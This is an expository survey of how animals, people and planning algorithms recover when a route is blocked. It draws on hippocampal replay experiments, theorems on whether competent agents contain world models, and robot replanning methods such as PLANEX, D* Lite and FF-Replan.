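The Tartarus results support neither side of the old dispute. A learner that repeated what had worked performed poorly and didn't match the animals' behavior well. A learner that planned with a full model did better than the rats, and better than people on the early trials, so it didn't match them well either. The learner that matched best falls between these two, because it stores where paths lead, but only on the assumption that it follows its usual routes.

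This learner retains the location of the reward and a set of predictions. These let it approach the goal from a new starting point and, after some experience, recover from a blocked route. But when it first sees a gap, it can't work out everything that the gap has made unreachable.

*A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (Diekmann and colleagues, 2023) uses a "default representation", the table of predictions an agent would have if it wandered at random. The table therefore reflects the layout rather than the agent's habitual routes. If a wall appears, the agent can add a correction to the table instead of relearning it all. De Cothi and colleagues did not test such a learner, but it might recover from a blockage faster than one using an ordinary successor representation, without a long search through possible routes.

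### The brain at a closed road

Because different kinds of stored information can produce similar routes, researchers have also studied what happens in the brain during a detour, particularly in the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus. The prefrontal cortex helps people plan and hold back habitual responses. The hippocampus is important for memory, and O'Keefe and Nadel identified it with the cognitive map.

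Spiers and Gilbert (2015), in *Solving the detour problem in navigation*, identified nine brain-imaging studies of people taking detours. All nine found more activity in the prefrontal cortex during detours than during a comparison condition. None found more in the hippocampus, and two found less. The hippocampus result was unexpected, because a detour seems to demand more from memory than a familiar route does.

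In one of the studies, researchers scanned the brains of licensed London taxi drivers as they drove through a detailed simulation of the city. Afterwards, the drivers watched a recording and reported what they had been thinking. This let the researchers distinguish noticing something unexpected from deciding on a new route, which did not always happen at the same time. Noticing a change was accompanied by activity towards the side of the prefrontal cortex, mainly on the right. Replanning also activated the frontopolar cortex, the very front of the prefrontal cortex.

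Two other studies tested whether this activity was just a response to seeing something new. In one, fences moved during the task, but only some of the moves affected the current route. The right prefrontal cortex responded when people needed a new route. In the other, people who had learned the streets of London's Soho watched a film of a journey and chose a turn before each junction. Sometimes the film didn't take the best turn, though nothing in the street showed that a detour was coming. The prefrontal cortex responded more to these detours than when people had been told which turn to select and the film took a different one. It therefore seems to respond to a failed plan, even when nothing visible has changed.

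Spiers and Gilbert suggest that the side of the prefrontal cortex signals the mismatch between the planned and actual paths, its front and upper parts help set a new subgoal, and the hippocampus simulates the new path. If so, the final goal must persist while the person heads for the subgoal. They say this model needs more data.

People may still need the hippocampus to get around a barrier, even if barriers don't make it more active. In the earliest of the nine studies, the hippocampus was more active when people found their own way through a virtual town than when they followed arrows, but barriers made no further difference. It might have been doing the same kind of work on open and blocked routes.

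### Detours after brain damage

Damage to the hippocampus provides a more direct test of whether detours depend on it. TT, a retired London taxi driver, had extensive damage to the hippocampus on both sides. He could still drive some routes through the simulated city well, but went badly wrong on others. His main problem was with routes that required London's minor roads, not with detours. Two other patients could describe detours in their home towns as well as healthy people could. A woman whose hippocampus had been abnormal since birth also found routes that worked, but they were longer than other people's.

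Rats show a similar mixture. Winocur and colleagues let rats learn their way around an environment, surgically damaged the hippocampus in some of them, and then blocked a route. Healthy rats readily switched to the next-best route, while the rats with damage took longer ways round and repeated some errors for days. The damaged rats still moved purposefully and did much better than rats that first entered the environment after their surgery. They had evidently kept the goal and some knowledge of the layout but lost the detail they needed to find the best detour. Spiers and Gilbert knew of no other study of how hippocampal damage affects detours in rats, so this result had little independent support at the time.

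These cases suggest that a rough map of a familiar area can survive outside the hippocampus. They also show that asking whether an agent has a map is too crude, because TT knew enough to get around a closed main road when another main road was available, but not when the best alternative was a side street.

### Replaying a route round a barrier

Researchers can investigate where a rat's brain stores a new obstacle by recording from individual cells. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. When researchers recorded these cells in Tolman and Honzik's maze, a block changed the cells' activity near it but had little effect on their activity further away. The rats quickly switched to another path, even though most of their map of places had stayed the same.

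Place cells also fire when a rat is standing still, many of them in quick succession and in an order that corresponds to a path through the surroundings. Researchers can work out the path because they know where each cell normally fires. The sequence is called replay, although the rat may never have taken that path.

*Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers* (Widloski and Foster, 2022) tested whether these paths change when obstacles move. Rats looked for liquid chocolate in a square arena with nine food wells. On every second trial, the chocolate was in the same "home" well, so the rats could learn to return there. Before each session, the experimenters chose a new home well and put six transparent barriers into six of twelve slots, which allows 924 arrangements. Some rats went through more than ninety sessions, so they could have confused the current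 layout with many earlier ones.

The replayed paths mostly went round the current barriers. To measure this, Widloski and Foster gave a path a high score when it ran alongside a nearby barrier and a low score when it ran straight at one. They then scored the same paths against the other 923 arrangements. In 27 of the 31 sessions with barriers, the real arrangement scored higher than at least 95 per cent of the others. We would expect this in only one or two sessions by chance.

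The place cells' usual firing locations changed much less. From one session to the next, individual cells counted as stable in about 58 per cent of comparisons, and the combined activity of all the cells at each location counted as stable in 87 per cent. The researchers suggest that the barriers may be stored as changes in the connections between place cells. The cells would still represent the same places, while the connections determined which place could follow which. Occasionally a replayed path went straight through a barrier, perhaps because traces of an earlier layout remained. But information about the barriers could also be stored elsewhere in the brain.

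The rats were more likely to visit the home well after a replay that ended there, and replayed paths matched their next movements better than their previous ones. We would expect this if rats used replay to plan. But some other process could have chosen the route, with replay merely reflecting the choice. The experimenters did not interrupt replay to see whether the rats would get lost, so their results can't rule this out.

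### How replay could correct old predictions

Replay might also repair a successor representation without the rat having to walk. In the example with two halls, the agent still valued the west hall at 8.1 after the passages were swapped. If it now replays the step from the west hall into room A and fully updates its table, its value for the west hall falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62, because it already knows that room A leads to the box with 2 coins. If it also replays the step from the east hall into room B, its value for the east hall rises to 8.1, and it will go east on its next trip.

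An agent with stored predictions and enough replay can therefore choose like one that computes a route when needed, but it does most of the computation in advance. It must also remember which steps are possible to replay them, so it has more than a table of predictions.

Bakermans, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay*, propose that replay carries information about new walls and rewards to distant parts of the map. A wall can change the best move at places far from it, and an animal that had to visit each place to learn this would learn slowly. In their simulations, an agent that stored a wall's location before finding the reward could choose well on its first visit to places behind the wall. An agent that began learning the layout only after finding the reward had to rediscover the wall. In recordings from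 rats, they also found that after replay from a newly discovered landmark, place-cell activity appeared or strengthened at the distant places the replay had covered.

### The first laps of an unexpected detour

A rat's brain can represent a new detour very quickly. In *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus*, Zhou, Sibille and Dragoi (2025) recorded brain activity in five rats as they ran around a familiar square track for food. The experimenters then replaced the middle 50 centimetres of one side with a 150-centimetre U-shaped detour. They later did the same on another side, and finally restored the original track. The rats slept between sessions.

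Place cells kept similar firing patterns on the unchanged parts of the track. On the detour, they formed a new pattern that was no more like their pattern on the missing straight piece than chance would predict, so the brain had not just stretched its old representation of that piece to fit the longer route.

While a rat runs, its place cells also fire in rapid sequences that sweep along the path several times a second. These sequences appeared on the detour within the first one or two laps. Zhou and colleagues found similar sequences in recordings made while the rats slept, before they had seen the detour, and concluded that the brain adapted patterns it already had. That might explain why the sequences appeared so quickly. But the detour was the only way through, so the experiment is better evidence of how rats learn a new route than of how they choose one.

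The rats kept a representation of the original route while it was closed, but the detour altered it. On the detour, their brain activity flickered between the patterns for the old and new routes, at different moments in the same brain rhythm. After the experimenters restored the straight piece of track, its pattern was somewhat different from before, and changes during the preceding sleep predicted part of that difference.

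## Does success at many goals show that an agent has a world model?

A mathematical proof could show what every successful agent has to store, whatever it is made of, whereas experiments can only show what particular animals and people store. The best-known attempt at such a proof is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). More than 1,700 works had cited that paper by 2024, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, although people still dispute whether it proves what its title claims.

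Conant and Ashby considered a system, such as the traffic around an airport, and a regulator, such as the control tower. The system's state and the regulator's action together determine an outcome. They called regulation successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that the outcome's entropy is as low as possible. A yes-or-no outcome has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally likely and zero if the answer is always the same.

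Suppose that, in some state of the system, the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always producing the one that is more common overall. So all the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome, and it can use just one of them without raising the entropy. The simplest optimal regulator has a fixed action for each state of the system. Conant and Ashby called it a model because a mapping, which is any rule that assigns one action to each state, relates the system's states to the regulator's actions.

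Conant and Ashby's definition counts any mapping from the system's states to the regulator's actions as a model, even one that assigns the same action to every state. Suppose the system is the weather outside a photographer's darkroom and the outcome is the amount of light in the room. A regulator that always keeps the shutter closed makes the outcome perfectly predictable, and it counts as a model of the weather although it contains no information about the weather. Their definition of success is also odd, because it requires only that the outcome have as little entropy as possible. A heating system that kept a house at exactly 5 degrees would succeed, since the entropy of the temperature would be zero.

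Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, but dismissed these as "unnecessarily complex". Wentworth (2021) pointed out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that their proof also assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system, so a regulator that merely copied its input would count as a model. Li and colleagues think the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

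### Not knowing the task in advance

Wentworth proved a different theorem that comes closer to the original claim. In it, an agent receives information and must decide what to keep before it learns which task it faces. Suppose a delivery robot passes a north door and a south door in the morning and gets its errand in the afternoon, when it can no longer see either door. The robot has to remember whether each door was open if its errand could take it through either one, but it can forget about the south door if every possible errand goes through the north.

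If the robot only glimpsed the doors, it may also have to remember how likely each is to be open, because a long detour could be worth taking when that chance is 60 per cent but not when it is 80. Wentworth assumed that the tasks are varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities call for different choices in at least one task. He showed that the least information that lets an agent make the best choice every time is then the full set of probabilities implied by what it has seen.

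This helps explain why some agents need much more memory than others. Six labels were enough for the robot with the four cells because its designers knew its one task in advance. However, Wentworth's result applies only to agents that choose optimally and store as little as possible. A robot that stored a complete video of its morning would perform just as well.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, ask instead when an observer can interpret an agent as having beliefs. They consider pairs made up of an inner state of the agent and a state of the environment. They call the agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable pairs that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can then treat each inner state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in the set. These beliefs change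 consistently as the agent acts and senses.

Every good regulator has beliefs in this sense, but they can be trivial. The darkroom regulator has only one inner state, so its belief is always that the weather could be anything. Virgo and colleagues accept that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, and that another observer might attribute different ones. The beliefs are also guaranteed to be true until something pushes the agent and environment out of the set, whereas a representation, as defined here, must be able to be wrong.

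### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, set out to prove something stronger, that an agent which is competent at enough goals must have learned how its environment works. This challenges Brooks's view that agents can use the world as its own model. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. There are at least two actions. Taking an action in a state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability *P*, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
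- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then immediately switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
- The agent is a policy that receives the goal and everything that has happened so far and gives one definite action. For every goal of depth *n* or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If no agent could do better than 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.25 succeeds with a probability of at least 0.6.

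Under these assumptions, somebody who can only ask the policy what it would do can estimate every transition probability. The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 0.5, *n* = 101 and δ = 0, this is √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. Some other cases are:

| True probability *P* | Depth *n* | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
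| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0 | 0.014 |

An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate can therefore reveal as much as a perfect agent if its goals are ten times as deep. The last row matters for obstacles because they are often rare. The error in that row can be larger than the probability itself, so an agent could perform perfectly at goals of depth 101 while treating a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible.

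The proof uses goals that amount to bets. Suppose a door opens on three pushes out of ten on average, and we give a robot this goal: either turn left and then have the door open on at most *k* of the next ten pushes, or turn right and then have it open on more than *k* of them. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, and there is no time limit, so all that matters is which way it turns first. The chances are:

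| *k* | At most *k* openings (turn left) | More than *k* openings (turn right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

A perfect robot turns right for *k* = 2 and left for *k* = 3. Someone who sees it switch at 3 can estimate that the door opens with probability 3/10. This requires a goal of depth 21, because each of the ten pushes involves two subgoals (being at the door and pushing it, then getting the required result) and the first turn adds one more.

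With fifty pushes, the depth is 101. If the door opens half the time, a perfect robot switches at *k* = 25. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may bet on the less likely result as long as that result is at least half as likely as the other, so it could switch anywhere from 23 to 27. The estimate is then between 0.46 and 0.54, so the error is at most 0.04, well within the guaranteed bound of 0.1.

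The proof also shows that an agent can reach many different places without a model. Since the goals have no time limit, a robot that keeps searching its environment will eventually reach any single destination, much as the maze robot with a counter did, even if it has no information about how likely a door is to open. But without such information, it could not choose well between alternatives with different chances of success. Ordinary tasks often involve such choices. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either try to repair a machine or look for an engineer, and needs to pick the option more likely to work.

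### Agents that care only about the next step

An agent doesn't need a world model if all its goals concern what happens immediately after its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even optimal choices for such goals can't be used to narrow down any transition probability. Suppose a robot faces a door with two buttons that are equally likely to open it. Pressing the left button is optimal whether both work 10 per cent of the time or 90 per cent, so we can't infer the probability from the robot's choice.

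The agent's choices still contain information about the world. If the left button works more often than the right, a robot that presses it has the right ranking of the two actions. But it needs only that ranking, which a set of stimulus-response rules can supply. The size of the chances matters when several steps have to succeed, because the agent then has to compare combinations of them. For example, one action that works 60 per cent of the time is better than two in a row that each work 70 per cent of the time, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

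### An experiment with twenty states

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. They trained ten agents for each of several amounts of experience, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The average errors included:

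| Random steps in training | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduced the error, but beyond a depth of about 50 they made little difference. Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own mistakes about the environment, since it kept falling with more training. The agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee for them. The procedure still worked because they did well on average.

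However, these agents were model-based, so the procedure only recovered estimates they had already stored. This is a reasonable test of the procedure, but it is not evidence that a model-free learner trained on many goals would come to encode a model, so we have to rely on the proof for that claim.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that flips a coin to decide which way to turn wins each of the earlier bets half the time. Its chance of success is therefore always at least half the best possible, even if it knows nothing about doors. The guarantee is also weaker than in the original theorem. For a door that opens half the time, fifty pushes and a failure rate of zero,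 the largest possible error rises from 0.07 to about 0.11.

Cifuentes also proved that his result holds when the agent cannot fully observe its environment, even if every state looks the same to the agent. This seems absurd at first, because it is hard to see why success would require a robot to know the odds of a door opening if the robot can never tell that it is at a door.

This is because the goals still refer to the true states. After its first turn, a blindfolded robot can wander and push at random until it has pushed the door fifty times, even though it can't tell when it has done so. Its only real decision is the first turn, and it needs the odds to make it. Cifuentes points out that if we state the goals in terms of what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looks the same can be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. He also suspects that the result might fail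 if slow success counted for less, because wandering would no longer be optimal. His extension therefore doesn't show that an agent with poor senses needs a model of hidden states for ordinary tasks.

In another of his results, the agent only has to succeed at choices between two sequences, such as three successes in a row or five failures in a row, rather than at choices involving the enormous number of ways to get at most 25 openings out of 50.

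### A model that nobody consults

Suppose a robot looks up its actions in a universal plan, a table that covers every goal and every possible history. Under the theorem's assumptions, we could recover the transition probabilities from this table. But the information is spread over many entries, and the robot couldn't use it to predict anything without a procedure for querying the table.

Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. Baker and colleagues described the same difference between information that an agent could use and information that it does use. So Brooks could still be right that an agent can act without consulting a model. But agents that meet the theorem's conditions cannot avoid acquiring the information in the model. If a domain is too complicated to model, no amount of model-free training will produce an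 agent with a low failure rate at deep goals there.

The theorem doesn't address whether an agent must also remember its goal and what has happened so far to get past an obstacle, because the policy receives the goal and the full history at every step. A robot halfway through its fifty pushes therefore doesn't have to remember its goal or how often the door has opened, whereas a real robot would have to store both or find them in its surroundings.

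The theorem's most serious limitation here is that it assumes the transition probabilities never change. An obstacle that is always there, or that appears with a fixed probability, is part of the environment the agent has mastered. But suppose a door that used to open nine times out of ten is now permanently jammed. The agent's choices may still reflect a probability of 0.9. If so, it no longer does well at goals involving the door, and the theorem no longer applies to it. Counting "jammed" as one of the door's states would avoid this, but because the agent always sees the state, it would know about the jam from anywhere in the building and never meet it unexpectedly.

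Richens and colleagues also describe a version of the theorem in which the agent is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs rather than in reality. The same procedure then recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true. For the jammed door, it would give 0.9 until the agent revised its model. This version is more relevant to understanding surprise, but it assumes that the agent has a model.

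### Doing well in a changed world

An earlier theorem does cover changes in the environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent needs a causal model to cope with enough such changes. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities, so an agent can use it to predict what happens when someone interferes with one of them.

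Suppose a courier has to choose between two roads. The high road always takes 40 minutes. The low road takes 30 minutes when dry and 60 when flooded, so it is the better choice if the chance of a flood is below one in three. A flood switches on a warning lamp that the courier can see. While the lamp works, a courier who knows that floods cause it to light would do as well as one who has only noticed that the lamp and floods go together. Then a vandal jams the lamp so that it is always on, and both couriers hear about it. The first will ignore the lamp and go by how common floods are. The second can't work this out, because the same records would fit a world in which the lamp caused the floods.

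In Richens and Everitt's theorem, a change can fix a variable at some value, alter it by a rule that ignores the other variables, or be a random mixture of such changes. The agent is told which change has occurred and must choose well without practice in the changed world. If it chooses optimally after every such change, its choices determine the causal model of everything that affects its success. If its choices are slightly worse than optimal, they determine an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Exceptions occur only in finely balanced environments, such as those where a variable affects how much the results vary but not their average.

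The proof again uses the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose we want the probability *r* that rain floods the road. We tell the courier that the lamp is broken, that we will flood the road ourselves with probability *m*, and that otherwise we will make it rain. The chance of a flood is *m* + (1 − *m*)*r*, and the courier should switch to the high road when this reaches one third. If the switch comes at *m* = 1/6, then *r* = (1/3 − 1/6)/(1 − 1/6) = 1/5. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* explains the general idea as working backwards from the things that directly affect success to their causes, and then to the causes of those causes.

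A causal model contains more than the transition model that new goals require. A transition model gives the probability of the next state as a whole. If the state includes both the lamp and the road, the model can predict that they will change together without specifying which causes the other. Such a model is enough for any new goal as long as nobody tampers with the lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

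The theorem applies to agents that cope with changes to every variable in their environment. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have a less complete causal model. For example, a delivery robot that can deal with any closed door might have no information about what causes floods.

Their proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment. This holds for the courier, whose choice of road doesn't affect the flood, but not for a robot walking round a wall, which changes its own position with every step. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this assumption and applies the results to tasks with many steps and incomplete observations.

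The assumption that the agent knows what has changed is harder to get around, since someone who meets an unexpected obstacle usually doesn't know. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to an unknown change is harder than adapting to a known one, so it must require at least as much knowledge. This is correct, but it applies only to agents that do adapt. If the courier can't find out about the vandal, no amount of causal knowledge will make the courier's choices as good as those of someone who has been told. An agent facing unknown changes also needs a way to detect them.

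*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) proposes that such an agent keep probabilities for each combination of a present state and a possible change. Suppose floods happen on one day in five, the lamp is reliable unless someone has jammed it on, and the courier sees that it is lit. If the courier had put the chance of a jam at 10 per cent, the chance of a flood is now 0.2/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 71 per cent, and the high road is better. With a 60 per cent chance of a jam instead, the chance of a flood is about 29 per cent, and the low road is better. The calculation covers only changes the courier has already listed, so it gives no weight to a landslide blocking the low road if nobody thought of landslides.

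## How does a planner find a new plan after a surprise?

A courier who never thought of landslides can still recover from one by marking the low road as closed and planning again. To do this well, a planner has to notice that its plan no longer works and find a new one before the delay does too much harm. Robotics researchers have worked on both problems since around 1970.

### Plans made of preconditions and effects

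In classical planning, the state of the world is a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, which must be on the list before the agent can take the action, and effects, which add facts to the list or delete them. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions are true when the agent reaches it and the goal is true at the end.

This format comes from STRIPS, the planning program for Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute worked on from 1966 to 1972. In a simple example from Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, the robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2, and a door joins the rooms. The goal is to have the box in room 1. The robot has two kinds of action:

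| Action | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through a door from *x* to *y* | robot in *x*; door joins *x* and *y* | robot in *x* | robot in *y* |
| Push a box through a door from *x* to *y* | robot and box in *x*; door joins *x* and *y* | robot and box in *x* | robot and box in *y* |

STRIPS works backwards from the goal. Pushing the box from room 2 to room 1 would achieve it, but the robot has to be in room 2 first. It can get there by going through the door, and the preconditions for that are already true. So the plan is to go through the door and then push the box back through it.

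### Shakey's triangle tables

While Shakey carried out a plan, a program called PLANEX monitored its progress. PLANEX used a triangle table, which records the facts that each action relies on and where those facts come from. For the box plan, the important entries are:

| | True at the start | Added by going through | Added by pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Going through relies on** | robot in room 1; door joins the rooms | | |
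| **Pushing relies on** | box in room 2; door joins the rooms | robot in room 2 | |
| **The goal relies on** | | | box in room 1 |

The upper right of the table is empty because an action can't rely on anything that it or a later action adds.

To check whether the robot can resume the plan at a particular action, PLANEX takes that action's row and every row below it, but only the columns for the start and for earlier actions. Fikes and colleagues called these entries a kernel, and they are the facts that the rest of the plan needs but won't produce. The kernel for pushing is that the box and the robot are in room 2 and the door joins the rooms. The goal's kernel is just that the box is in room 1.

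After every action, PLANEX checks the kernels from the goal backwards and resumes the plan at the first one that is true. It can respond to a surprise in several ways:

- If the robot fails to get through the door, only the kernel for going through is true, so it repeats that action.
- If somebody else has already moved the box into room 1, the goal's kernel is true, so the robot skips the push and stops.
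- If somebody has taken the box to room 3, no kernel is true, and PLANEX asks STRIPS for a new plan.

PLANEX uses the facts to determine where to resume the plan, so the robot does not have to remember its place, as it would if it followed a bare list of moves.

Fikes and colleagues considered computing a new plan after every action but decided it would take too much computing time, as their computer needed over twelve minutes to find one seven-step plan. To make each plan more reusable, they replaced specific rooms and doors with variables where possible. Suppose a robot is going through a second room to reach a third and finds the last door locked. PLANEX may be able to reuse the first part of the plan with different rooms and send the robot around through a fourth.

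*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) traces how Fikes expected an early version of PLANEX to cope with a badly mistaken model. The task is to push three boxes together. Boxes 1 and 2 are in room 1, and box 3 is in room 2. The model has box 1 in the wrong place, omits box 5, and shows the door between the rooms as open when it is shut.

1. The robot drives towards box 1 and bumps into box 5. It backs away, takes a picture and adds box 5 to its model. The kernel for going to box 1 is still true, so it tries again by another route.
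2. Box 1 isn't where the model has it. The robot takes another picture and corrects the position. Boxes 1 and 2 turn out to be together already, so PLANEX skips the push.
3. The robot reaches the door, finds it shut and corrects the model again. Now no kernel is true. STRIPS looks for a way to make any of the old plan's kernels true, and finds a five-step route through room 3 that brings box 3 into room 1.
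4. The robot returns to the old plan for its last action, which is to push box 3 up to box 2.

The goal, the old plan with the reasons for its steps, and a corrected world model persist through these surprises. However, PLANEX checks its kernels against the model, so it can respond only to what the robot has noticed. If the robot had learned, while still looking for box 1, that the door was shut, no kernel would have been true, and it would have replanned before driving to the door.

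### Treating unknown ground as free

Shakey's model covered the rooms it worked in, even if some details were wrong, but a robot in unknown terrain has to plan through places it has no information about. A common solution is to assume that unknown ground is free and plan the shortest path to the goal. The robot follows that path until it detects an obstacle on it, then adds the obstacle to its map and plans again from where it is. The agent whose map omitted the U-shaped wall in effect did the same.

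The robot's assumption that unknown ground is free is often false, but the robot tends to find out when it matters because it goes to the places it wrongly assumed were free. If it assumed unknown ground was blocked, it might find no path and never check.

Koenig and Likhachev, in *Fast Replanning for Navigation in Unknown Terrain*, explain why this method always ends on a finite grid. The robot either follows its current path to the goal or discovers that a planned move is blocked. It can discover this only once for each move, so it eventually reaches the goal or finds that no path exists. The Bug algorithms give a similar guarantee while storing only a few numbers, but this robot keeps a map and can use everything it has learned about the terrain. The argument depends on obstacles staying where they are.

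### How D* Lite reuses its last search

A robot that plans like this may have to find a new shortest path many times on one journey, and in a large area each search from scratch could take minutes. Yet most of the last search's results are still correct. In one of Koenig and Likhachev's examples, the first unexpected obstacle changed the distance to the goal for only about 15 per cent of cells. Their method, D* Lite, recomputes only distances that may have changed and that matter for the robot's path. *D\* Lite* (Koenig and Likhachev, 2002) introduced it as a simpler alternative to an earlier method called D*.

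D* Lite searches backwards from the goal because a location's distance to the goal doesn't change when the robot moves, whereas its distance from the robot does (Leavitt, Ayton and colleagues, *Incremental Path Planning*, 2016).

For each cell *s*, the method stores two estimates of the distance to the goal. The stored value *g*(*s*) is the result of the last time D* Lite processed the cell, or infinity if it never has. The look-ahead value *rhs*(*s*) comes from the stored values of the neighbouring cells:

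rhs(s) = the smallest value of c(s, s′) + g(s′) over all neighbours s′ of s.

Here *c*(*s*, *s*′) is the cost of moving from *s* to *s*′, which is 1 for a possible move and infinity for an impossible one. The goal's look-ahead value is always 0. A cell is inconsistent if its two values differ, which means its stored value no longer fits its neighbours' values. D* Lite keeps a queue of exactly these cells.

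The planner first processes the cells that could matter most to the robot. A cell's priority is the smaller of its two values plus a lower bound on its distance from the robot. The cell with the lowest total goes first, and ties go to the cell with the smaller value. The search stops when the robot's own cell is consistent and no cell in the queue could lead to a shorter path.

### One blocked cell

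In an example from Koenig and Likhachev, a robot R has to get from B1 to the goal G in E3. It can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells and sense which of them are blocked. It knows that B2 and C2 are blocked (#), but has not yet discovered that D2 is blocked too (x).

```
     1  2  3
A    .  .  .
B    R  #  .
C    .  #  .
D    .  x  .
E    .  .  G
```

The first search stores a value of 0 for E3, 1 for D2 and D3, 2 for C1 and 3 for B1, then stops. The robot always moves to the neighbour with the lowest stored value, so its path is B1, C1, D2, E3.

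At C1, it senses that D2 is blocked. D* Lite sets the cost of every move into or out of D2 to infinity and updates the look-ahead values of D2 and its neighbours. D2's look-ahead value becomes infinite because no move from there is possible. C1's look-ahead value rises from 2 to 4 because its best neighbour now appears to be B1, which has a stored value of 3.

That 4 is misleading, since B1 was three moves from the goal only by way of C1 and D2. To avoid such circular estimates, D* Lite doesn't replace a stored value that is too low with the look-ahead value straight away. It first sets the stored value to infinity and updates the neighbours. The second search goes as follows:

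1. D2 has priority 1 + 1 = 2. Its stored value goes from 1 to infinity.
2. C1 has priority 2 + 0 = 2. Its stored value goes from 2 to infinity.
3. E2 has priority 1 + 2 = 3. Its stored value goes from infinity to 1, which makes D1's look-ahead value 2.
4. D1 has priority 2 + 1 = 3. Its stored value goes from infinity to 2, which makes C1's look-ahead value 3.
5. C1 now has priority 3 + 0 = 3. Its stored value goes from infinity to 3, and the search stops.

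These are all the cells for which either value changed, with the stored value before the look-ahead value:

| Cell | After the first search | When the robot senses D2 | After the second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2 | 1, 1 | 1, ∞ | ∞, ∞ |
| C1 | 2, 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |
| D1 | ∞, 2 | ∞, 3 | 2, 2 |
| E2 | ∞, 1 | ∞, 1 | 1, 1 |
| E1 | ∞, 2 | ∞, ∞ | ∞, 2 |
| B1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 4 |

The robot goes on to D1, E2 and E3. B1's stored value is still 3, although the true distance is now 4. D* Lite doesn't correct it because the robot doesn't need to go back to B1. It also doesn't recompute D3's value of 1, which the blocked cell did not affect.

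A search from scratch would also have taken five steps here, so D* Lite saves no steps on such a small grid. Koenig and Likhachev tested larger grids of 129 by 129 cells, with about 40 per cent of the cells blocked. Over a whole journey, D* Lite processed 2,856 cells on average and took 2.8 milliseconds to plan. The faster of two versions of A*, a standard method that searches from scratch each time, processed 8,722 cells and took 7.3 milliseconds. The original D* processed fewer cells than D* Lite, 2,138, but took 4.3 milliseconds. According to IDM Lab's *Fast Replanning*, a Mars rover and the winner of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars, have used D* Lite or related methods.

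A robot using D* Lite keeps its goal, its map and the two values for each cell when it meets an obstacle. It doesn't need to store a path, because it can find its next move by comparing the values of neighbouring cells.

### Treating chance as certainty

D* Lite can find a way round a blocked cell, but it assumes that a possible move always succeeds. Probabilistic planners are designed for actions that can turn out in several ways. Many of them compute a policy for every situation that might arise, so they have the same problem with size as universal plans. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe a much simpler approach:

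1. Convert the problem into one without chance.
2. Find a plan for that problem with FF, a fast classical planner.
3. Follow the plan until the result of an action differs from what the plan predicted.
4. Plan again from the new situation.

They tried two ways of removing chance. One keeps only the most likely outcome of each action. The other turns every possible outcome into a separate action that the planner can choose. For example, if a robot arm sometimes drops a block on the table while trying to pick it up, "drop the block on the table" becomes an action that always works, and the planner might choose it as a quick way to get the block onto the table.

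The version of FF-Replan that assumes each action will have its most likely outcome won the first international probabilistic planning competition, in 2004, although most other entrants used methods designed to handle chance. Each planner had fifteen minutes for thirty attempts at a problem. FF-Replan did especially well at stacking blocks and delivering boxes, where a failed action did little harm and could be retried.

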